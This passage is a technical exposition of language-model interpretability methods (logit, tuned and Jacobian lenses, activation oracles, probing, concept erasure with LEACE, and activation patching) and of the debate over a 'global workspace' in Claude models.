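A probe can find only the property its designer chose. A lens instead gives a score to every word in the vocabulary. The three main lenses differ in what they do to the vector h from layer ℓ before applying the model's own final steps:

logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))

tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Jacobian lens: softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the model's final rescaling.

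The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, on the assumption that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This works fairly well in late layers, but according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced the tuned lens and describes each layer as updating a prediction of the next token. The *Tuned Lens* software documentation explains that vectors may rotate, shift or stretch between layers, so the method learns a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ to undo these changes. The lens is trained to minimise the KL divergence between its output and the model's final prediction (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026, *How Do LLMs Use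 Their Depth?*).

That objective rewards the lens for guessing the final word correctly, however it does so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) tested all three lenses on a prompt whose unstated middle step was Mars and whose answer was "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the network and skipped Mars. The paper also found that A_ℓ had almost no effect in early layers. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so that advantage was not evidence about the text.

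Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens as an alternative. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in this case of how much each number in the final vector changes when a number in the layer-ℓ vector changes slightly. Their matrix is an average of such tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over a thousand texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Because the average includes later positions, the lens shows which words a vector tends to make the model produce at position t or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

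This lens assumes that small changes have roughly linear effects and that an average over many texts is a fair guide to the current one. Gurnee and colleagues found that it recovered known intermediate words better than the other two on all six types of prompt they tried, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on questions with several steps. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They regard this as a good sign because the lens isn't designed to predict the output.

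Results from other groups are less impressive. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that Minerva-7B suppressed. In the upper-middle layers, the Jacobian lens found them in 25 prompts and the logit lens found them in 21. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

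All three lenses can output only single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears in the Jacobian lens as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens's averaged matrix fails to read them.

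### Concepts that don't point at words

Lenses can also miss information because it lies in directions that have little to do with the next word. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small and passed each component's output through the logit lens. For attention, the result was at an angle of 75 to 96 degrees to the model's final word scores in every layer. At 90 degrees, an output neither supports nor opposes the final prediction. On average, the word the model eventually chose did not reach the top of the logit lens and stay there until layer 9.2.

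Oskin argues that this placement has a function. Attention averages vectors from several positions, so if those vectors pointed at words, the average would blur one position's prediction into another's. To test this, Oskin rotated the value vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions, which increased the model's error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The ratio fell to 1.05 when each position kept its own rotated value without averaging, so the harm came from mixing values across positions.

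These angles are easy to overinterpret. GPT-2 has about 50,000 word directions in a 768-dimensional space, so hardly any vector can be at right angles to all of them. A lens will still return words for an "off-axis" vector, but they may have nothing to do with the concept the vector represents. A researcher could still find that concept with a probe if they thought to look for it, or with the Jacobian lens if later layers usually turned it into a word.

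### Readers that answer in plain language

A more flexible reader is another language model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model under study to answer questions about its activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer they add an activation v to the vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

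h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Researchers trained these oracles on about a million examples, such as questions about a hidden instruction or requests to give the words before or after the activation. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. It couldn't have copied the word from the prompt, because the prompt didn't contain it.

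On other tests, the reader may not need the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked questions such as which currency a country uses. A reader trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did the ordinary model when it received only the text. For Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68% and the reader 61%.

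Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people and gave its activations to a reader that hadn't learned them. The reader got none right if the facts were fictional. When they were real countries, foods and sports assigned to the people at random, its answers matched stereotypes associated with the names better than the facts the model had learned. In the reverse test, a reader that had learned the facts received activations from a model that hadn't, and still answered 12 to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Li and colleagues say a faithful reader would score zero. That seems too strict, because each question had at most ten possible answers and some guesses would be right by chance, but 45% is hard to explain that way.

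The question can itself suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10%. Their own method asks no question. One model writes a description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. They score the result as

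1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

and reach 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The descriptions still make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. Broad themes are more reliable than details. Nor does a high score guarantee that a description covers what matters, since Salfati found that GPT-2 could keep 99% of the variation in a layer and still predict far worse.

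An explanation's omission of a concept is also weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activation contains them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle and an autoencoder given the same activations produced answers with only a minority of concepts in common.

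### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the value along one direction in a layer is +1 if the user writes in English and −1 if not, and the value along another is +1 if an attached document is in English and −1 if not. All four combinations are equally common, and a probe must predict whether the two values match. No weighted sum of the values separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the best linear probe assigns a 50% probability to a match every time and extracts 0 bits. A probe with a small hidden layer can extract the full bit.

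Whether the layer represents the match therefore depends on the reader, and the most informative reader resembles the parts of the network that read the layer next. An attention head's value matrix is linear, so the head couldn't copy the match directly. An MLP could compute the match and add the result to the residual stream along a dedicated direction. Linear V-information would then rise from 0 to 1 bit, while Shannon information would not increase.

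Other properties involve several positions at once. In dependency parsing, the task is to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, and the vector for one word can't identify another by its place in the sentence unless the model has already stored that place. Hewitt and Liang's probe for this task compares the vector at position i with the vector at every position j:

softmax over j of (h_jᵀ A h_i)

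The probe's scores have the same form as an attention head's, except that a head has limited width and can only look at earlier positions, so the probe roughly tests what a single head could look up. It reached 89.0% accuracy on real grammar and 82.4% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% on real grammar but 93.0% on the control task. The number of positions also matters for natural-language readers. Li and colleagues could reconstruct the input text well from a layer's vectors at all positions, but less well from the vector at one position.

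The last difficulty is that a reader may be powerful enough to do the whole task itself. A second language model as capable as the first will output "Austin" when given the eight embeddings of the Dallas prompt. By the definition, the embeddings then represent Austin for that reader, and so does every layer that preserves the prompt. Hewitt and Liang note that, more generally, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input.

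One remedy is to subtract what the same kind of reader can get from the embeddings:

gain = I_V(h_ℓ → Y) − I_V(h_0 → Y)

*Data Checklist* describes a related measure, conditional V-information, which excludes information that another input already provides. If linear probes extract 0.2 bits about the state from the embeddings and 0.85 bits from layer 20, the gain is 0.65 bits. The second language model would extract almost the full bit from either the embeddings or layer 20, so its gain would be near zero. It can already do the same computation as the first 20 layers.

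## What can be read at each layer

At the bottom of the network, the vector at each position mostly encodes the token there. Higher layers add information about the rest of the word, its grammatical role, its meaning in context and facts about whatever it names. These additions overlap, and researchers disagree about how strictly they follow a sequence. Some of this disagreement comes from using different probes or lenses.

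### From word pieces to facts

Long or unusual words take up several tokens, which the early layers have to join. The head that Lad and colleagues found for "refurbishments" helps join them. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign of this joining in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained probes to recover the current and preceding tokens from the vector at each position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, this information faded quickly in the early layers, as if the whole word had replaced its pieces.

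For names, the network also has to retrieve facts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so the vector there represents both the current token and the previous one. MLPs use this combination to add facts about the player, such as basketball and Chicago. The word "sport" comes later, so the network has to retrieve these facts without it, and most of them will go unused. In the Dallas prompt, the question comes before the name, so retrieval could be more selective.

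The best-known claim about the order of such steps concerns BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Older language software usually ran a fixed series of programs. One tagged parts of speech, the next worked out sentence structure, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which noun each pronoun referred to. In the 2019 paper *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on weighted mixes of BERT's layers and found the same order, with parts of speech lowest in the network and pronoun reference highest. They also noted that on individual sentences BERT could revise a low-level decision after making a higher-level one.

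Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined this evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and found no conclusive support for the pipeline. When they also took token positions, training rounds and random seeds into account, they found stronger patterns than those based on depth. Probes are also a poor way to establish the order of computation, because the residual stream keeps most of what the layers add, so a property may be easiest to read well above the layer that computed it.

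A model can also use grammatical information that doesn't appear in a lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, correctly continued it with "unacceptable", but "adjective" was never among the Jacobian lens's top words. When the question before the passage asked for the part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the same text.

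### Early guesses and later corrections

Gupta and colleagues cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and used a tuned lens to read a guess about the next token at every layer. They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of ordinary text. In Pythia's first layer, they made up more than 75% of the lens's top guesses, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these guesses, and nearly all first-layer guesses of tokens outside the hundred most frequent.

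The team calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". On this account, early layers predict common words because they have gathered too little context to do better, and later layers replace those words with ones that fit.

The tuned lens could produce much of this pattern by itself. It is trained to match the model's final predictions, so when a vector contains nothing useful, guessing common words works best. At the same depths, the logit lens mostly returned rare words. Gupta and colleagues tested for one kind of bias by reducing the weight of the word "the" by a factor of 1,000 and retraining the tuned lens. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, so its frequency in the lens's training doesn't fully explain the result. The vectors also seem to contain some information about the next word. About a fifth of the early guesses survive, whereas "the" makes up only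 4 to 5% of text, so always guessing "the" would probably do worse. These results don't show whether later layers use the early guesses, which the word "refine" seems to imply.

Some words also reach the top of the lens's ranking at earlier layers than others. The table gives the average layer, out of 32 in Pythia 6.9B, at which the model's final prediction first ranked top.

| Predicted token | Layer (approximate) |
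|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 |
| One-token fact | 15 |
| Three-token fact, first token | 27 |
| Three-token fact, second token | 20 |
| Three-token fact, third token | 12 |

Once a model has written "New York", it needs little further work to predict "City". Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a multi-token answer takes more layers than a single-token answer because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. This explanation is uncertain because these figures include only correct answers. When the models answered incorrectly, multi-token answers did not on average need more layers than single-token answers.

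Gupta and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens. They gave the models two tasks, each with four worked examples: labelling the sentiment of a sentence "positive" or "negative", and answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with A, B, C or D. They then copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment run into the same layer of an MMLU run. Pythia still answered with one of the four letters when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it beyond a transition around the middle of the network.

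Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the valid options and then chooses among them. The patch is good evidence for the first step, because attention heads in the remaining layers can still bring in the exam question's options after an early patch but apparently can't after a late one. It is weaker evidence for the second step, because the test measures only which set the answer comes from, and the model might have computed the right answer elsewhere in the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the switch under patching did not happen at the depth the lens predicted. The lens's top candidates had included lower-case letters and "neutral", which was not an option, and this delayed its estimate.

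### What the middle layers hold

The tuned lens tends to skip unstated steps, as it did with Mars, so it gives a poor picture of what the middle layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues instead used their Jacobian lens, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This lens assigns a direction to every word in the vocabulary. There are more words than dimensions, so a mixture of enough word directions could reproduce any vector. The team therefore considered only mixtures of a few word directions, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of these mixtures the J-space.

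From about 38% to 92% of the way up the network, the lens returned words that were neither the current token nor the next one. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens gave "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven". When the larger Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked number at the last position was 21, then 42 about 8% of the depth higher, and 49 only in the final layers. Above 92%, the readings switched to the next token.

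At each position, about 25 word directions were active, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the vectors. This doesn't mean that the model holds 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 processed lists of unrelated words, only about six of the preceding words appeared in the lens at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had processed the first few, including animals that came later in the list. Here the vector seems to represent the category, which the lens can express only as many individual animal names.

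To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped them. Let V hold the directions for two words, such as "spider" and "ant", and let c be the amount of each in the vector h. Then

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts and everything else in h stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

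The swap might change the answer directly, bypassing any second step, if the direction for "spider" partly overlaps with the one for "8". In that case, swapping the middle step should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two swaps and found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive, but in an independent test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

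Another control tested whether these directions matter more than others that represent the same concept. The researchers built a probe for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in 6% when the word directions were held at their original values. The remainder therefore seems to act mostly by making later layers rewrite the word directions.

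A shared direction should also work for many questions about the same thing. Swapping "France" for "China" gave the right new capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Failures were most common where the lens had barely detected the original concept, especially with numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

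### What fails and what survives without them

Gurnee and colleagues then found the ten most active word directions at every position, over a chosen range of layers, and deleted the vector's component along each. They left in place the directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because deleting those would have damaged the output directly.

When the intervention covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance barely changed on sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding an answer in a given passage, and multiple-choice exam questions. On school maths problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee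 and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace steps the model would otherwise have to hold in its vectors.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space. However, scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, also fell well below Haiku 4.5's. It may matter whether the model has to produce the fact or only recognise it in a list.

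Some experiments held the information fixed and changed only the task. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage with its internal directions for "Spanish" and "French" swapped. When asked for the language, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

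To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters the line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the model had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the model must represent the count in at least two ways, and the lens does not show the one that controls line breaks.

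A model may normally use a concept for a task even if it can still do the task after the concept is deleted. Nanda points out that the lens's directions are approximate, so ablating them removes only part of a concept. The remaining part may be enough for an easy task, particularly one where the prompt contains many clues to the same answer. This explanation fits the exam questions better than the line lengths, where the swap changed one use of the number but not the other.

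### The workspace claim and its critics

Gurnee and colleagues named their paper after global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialised brain processes run separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that they can all read from. The team claims only a functional resemblance and takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

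Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, objects that the lens is built from each direction's effect on what the model might output. If so, finding that these directions can be reported is not a discovery. Hoel argues that the other properties mostly follow from reportability, since information that strongly influences future output will naturally be available to later layers. The upper boundary of the workspace is also partly a choice. Word directions are at least as readable in the last layers, but Gurnee and colleagues exclude those layers because the readings there match the next token, a judgement they acknowledge was "somewhat post-hoc".

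On a more deflationary view, training would produce such directions in any capable model. A commenter on Hoel's essay, who works in AI, argues that any network that has to chain steps efficiently will store intermediate values in readable directions and reuse them, so the comparison with the brain adds no predictions. Supporters of the paper give similar explanations. Nanda expected some kind of working memory before seeing the results, because a model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one run has to keep the 7 somewhere. If many circuits write and read a concept, they need to use the same direction for it, and training may settle on one close to the concept's output direction because that is the only one they all share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *No Space Like J-Space*, adds that models learn to predict text written by people, who have such a workspace.

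These explanations are consistent with the experiments. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also think the J-space emerged because it is useful, and they count its emergence without explicit training as evidence for the theory. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory, so they're not neutral about it. Anthropic reports that the J-space is already present after pretraining, before the model learns to act as an assistant, so next-token prediction is apparently enough to produce it.

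The commenter says that a sharp switch, known as ignition, would distinguish a workspace from ordinary efficient storage. In the brain, a faint stimulus tends to enter awareness fully or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues tested for an equivalent in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", replacing the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the vector shifted smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country until the mixture passed a threshold, then jumped to the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. Hoel replies that the result only shows the model settling on an interpretation, which any model must do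 with an ambiguous input. The workspace theory also requires contents to compete for entry. Dehaene and colleagues mention a test of this, in which holding a concept in mind moderately worsened the model's arithmetic.

Tests on open models support the use of shared directions better than they support three distinct blocks of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the team compared the relative arrangement of the word directions between every pair of layers and found an early, a middle and a late block. They note that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are. Hoel points to a similar analysis of many open models that shows no sharp three-part structure. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a broad difference between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, visible even when the lens is fitted on a single prompt.

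In *J-space, open models*, Elie found three blocks in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. An AI agent designed and ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the text, and Elie doesn't claim expertise in the field, so the results need checking. One experiment tests the workspace idea in a new way. If the middle layers hold information, a small change there should affect the output for longer than a change elsewhere. In sequences of 128 tokens, the effect of a change in the middle layers seemed to level off after about 12 tokens. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, the plateau disappeared, and the effects of changes to the early layers lasted longest. The effects of changes to the deepest layers faded fastest.

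The readings may mix two kinds of content. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) separates the outputs that the Jacobian lens predicts into words that are about to appear and a few key concepts. This mixture could help explain why the boundary between the middle and last layers is hard to draw.

### One vector with two jobs

The fast fading in the deepest layers suggests a conflict built into the transformer. The vector at "Dallas" has to help predict the next word and also store context for later positions. A feature that is useful for one of these purposes may be useless for the other, and probing can't show which purpose the feature serves.

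In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) built models with two stacks of layers that share no weights: a state stack that stores context, and a prediction stack that reads from it and produces the next token. In the Two-tower version, each prediction layer reads the state layer at the same depth. In the Sequential version, every prediction layer reads the top state layer. Prediction positions can't read one another, so all their information about earlier text comes through the state stack. Kim trained the models on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The largest has 327 million parameters, not counting embeddings, which is very small by current standards.

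The two stacks handled different steps in copying repeated text. If "Dallas Cowboys" appears early in a document, a state head can record at "Cowboys" that the previous token was "Dallas". When "Dallas" appears again, a prediction head can find that record and copy "Cowboys". In the state stacks, the head that attended most to the previous token gave it 71 to 89% of its attention, compared with 17 to 39% in the prediction stacks. Prediction heads were generally better at finding the earlier match.

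Kim checked this division by ablating the three state heads that attended most to the previous token. This raised the error on tokens the model could have copied by 0.095 to 0.202 nats (a unit of prediction error), and the error on all tokens by only a third to a half as much. Ablating control heads raised the error on copyable tokens by 0.007 to 0.020 nats. In another test, Kim corrupted an earlier passage and restored the output of a single state head. This recovered 23 to 50% of the lost preference for the correct token in both Sequential models, but the result was weaker in some Two-tower runs.

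Linear probes measured how easily the previous and next tokens could be read from each stack, with a lower loss meaning easier to read. In a Sequential model with 12 layers in each stack, the loss for the previous token was still 2.03 at the top of the state stack. In the prediction stack, it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the next token became easier to read. The next token was harder to read from the top of the state stacks, where the loss was 4.8 to 5.4, than from the prediction stacks, where it reached 3.5 to 3.7. The state stacks' loss was close to the 5.24 that comes from using only the current token.

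An ordinary 12-layer transformer has to make this change within one vector. Its previous-token loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the model discarded much of its stored context in the last two layers. This fits the late switch to the next token in Claude and the way the deepest layers faded quickly in Elie's experiments.

After training, Kim also restricted what the prediction stack could read. Limiting it to the nearest 64 state positions raised error by 0.32 to 0.40 nats per token. The same restriction raised an ordinary transformer's error by 0.36 nats, so distant context matters about equally in both designs. In Two-tower, keeping only the lowest state layers did 2.5 to 5.4 times as much damage as keeping only the same number of top layers.

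This seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found that skipping layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B barely affected later tokens. But the upper state layers in Kim's models don't have to predict anything, so even the top ones can keep preparing context. In an ordinary transformer, the upper layers increasingly work on the next token, so they hold less information that later positions can use. Model size might also explain some of the difference.

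Kim's restrictions on the models don't fully explain the preference for late state. Sequential, which lets every prediction layer read the top of the state stack, had an error of 2.801 nats per token, compared with 2.838 for Two-tower and 2.865 for an ordinary transformer with the same amount of computation and the same number of non-embedding parameters. Sequential had a lower error than the ordinary transformer at all four sizes Kim tested.

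### Preparing for later tokens

When writing rhyming verse, a model can compute a rhyme word well before it needs to write it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for an unrelated word, the model often wrote a line that led up to that word.

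Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of plan in a newer model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it.

These examples have two possible explanations, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, training produces features that do nothing for the next token and help only later. This could happen because an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that token read from. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token may also be useful later. We therefore can't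 conclude from these examples that training builds features at one position for the sake of later ones.

To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models without letting errors on later tokens adjust the computation at earlier positions. The models could still use the earlier vectors when processing later tokens, but training did not optimize the vectors for that use. These models did much worse than ordinary ones on an artificial task designed to reward preparation, which is clear evidence of pre-caching. On ordinary text, small models trained this way did only slightly worse, so breadcrumbs could explain most of the information that small models pass to later positions. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

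Either pre-caching or breadcrumbs could explain the rhymes. A planned "light" makes "morning" more likely, so the plan helps predict nearby words as well as the end of the line. The facts about Michael Jordan are more likely to be pre-cached, because "basketball" is seldom useful for predicting the word straight after "Jordan". Kim's state stacks also suggest that breadcrumbs are not the ideal thing to store. The stacks had no prediction error of their own to reduce, and what they learned to store was of little use for reading off the next token directly, yet the models that relied on it predicted text better than an ordinary transformer.

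## When information is used to reach the correct answer

A model uses a piece of information at a given layer and position if changing only that information changes the answer or its probability. The vector at "Dallas" might encode Texas only because "Texas" is a likely next word, in which case the answer wouldn't depend on that information.

Most of the difficulty is in changing the state and nothing else. The vector has no separate slot for the state, so an edit that turns Texas into California may alter other things too, and the researcher has to show that those changes didn't affect the result.

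A probe doesn't change the model's computation, so even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer to detect whether a word began a phrase. The probe was 85% accurate, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The last step of the network evidently didn't need the information, though earlier layers may have. Control tasks wouldn't have revealed this, since they test whether the probe has memorised its labels.

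### Erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues erase a property by repeatedly training probes and deleting what they find. If a probe reads the property along a direction w, they replace each vector h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The new vector has no component along w, so the first probe gives every word the same score. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers train one on the edited vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common class.

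Deleting hundreds of directions could damage a model regardless of what they encode, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. Its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%, because in this test it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property erased | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random deletion (%) |
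|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The gap between the last two columns is the evidence that the model uses a property. The gap is large for parts of speech. It is small for grammatical relations because deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves the model almost nothing to work with, so I don't think that row shows much. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important the property was.

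*LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to erase a property with far fewer deletions. It rests on a theorem: no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. (This holds for the usual convex losses. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score may still rank pairs of examples better than chance.) LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

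r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. The matrix W "whitens" the data, making all directions equally variable and uncorrelated. P then keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x.

For example, suppose a city's vector is (s + n, n), where s is +1 for Texas and −1 for California, and n is the city's size relative to the average, which is unrelated to the state. A Texan city with n = 0.5 has the vector (1.5, 0.5). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 0.5), which also loses the size information in that number. LEACE gives (0.5, 0.5), because it removes s and keeps n, which it can estimate from the second number.

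To remove information about 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 directions, while the older method deleted 360. The layer where BERT appeared to use this information also changed. The older method did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Much of the older method's damage at layer 6 was therefore probably a side effect of deleting so many directions.

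The same work erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several models, starting from the lowest because each edit changes the vectors in the layers above. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that predicted from token frequencies alone would score 2.66, so the erasure must have pushed Pythia toward wrong predictions as well as removing information. The random deletions can't be used to check for this effect, because a few random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly miss anything the model relies on. Deleting an unrelated but equally important property would be a stricter test.

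Erasing a property without hurting performance doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it, either. LEACE removes only what linear probes can detect. In the earlier example of two matching languages, linear probes can't detect the match, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but an MLP could still compute it.

### Copying activations between runs

To measure how much a patch matters, researchers copy an activation from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one and compute

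score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same measure of the answer, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 4 when the prompt names Dallas, and trails it by 3 when the prompt names Oakland. Copying the vector at "Dallas" from layer 10 into the Oakland run gives "Austin" a lead of 3.3:

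(3.3 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 6.3 / 7 = 0.9

The patch restores 90% of the difference. If the same patch at layer 40 leaves "Austin" trailing by 2.3, the score is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1, which suggests that most of the necessary information has already moved to "is". The score can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots, and it becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run restores information, whereas copying corrupted ones into a clean run destroys it, and the two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry "Texas" to the last position and either is enough, destroying one copy doesn't change the answer, but restoring one copy corrects it. If the answer needs two different pieces of information, destroying either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA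 3.1 8B* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. The experiment had to restore both the activations at earlier numbers and the last token's query, because in the corrupted run that query didn't direct attention to the right positions.

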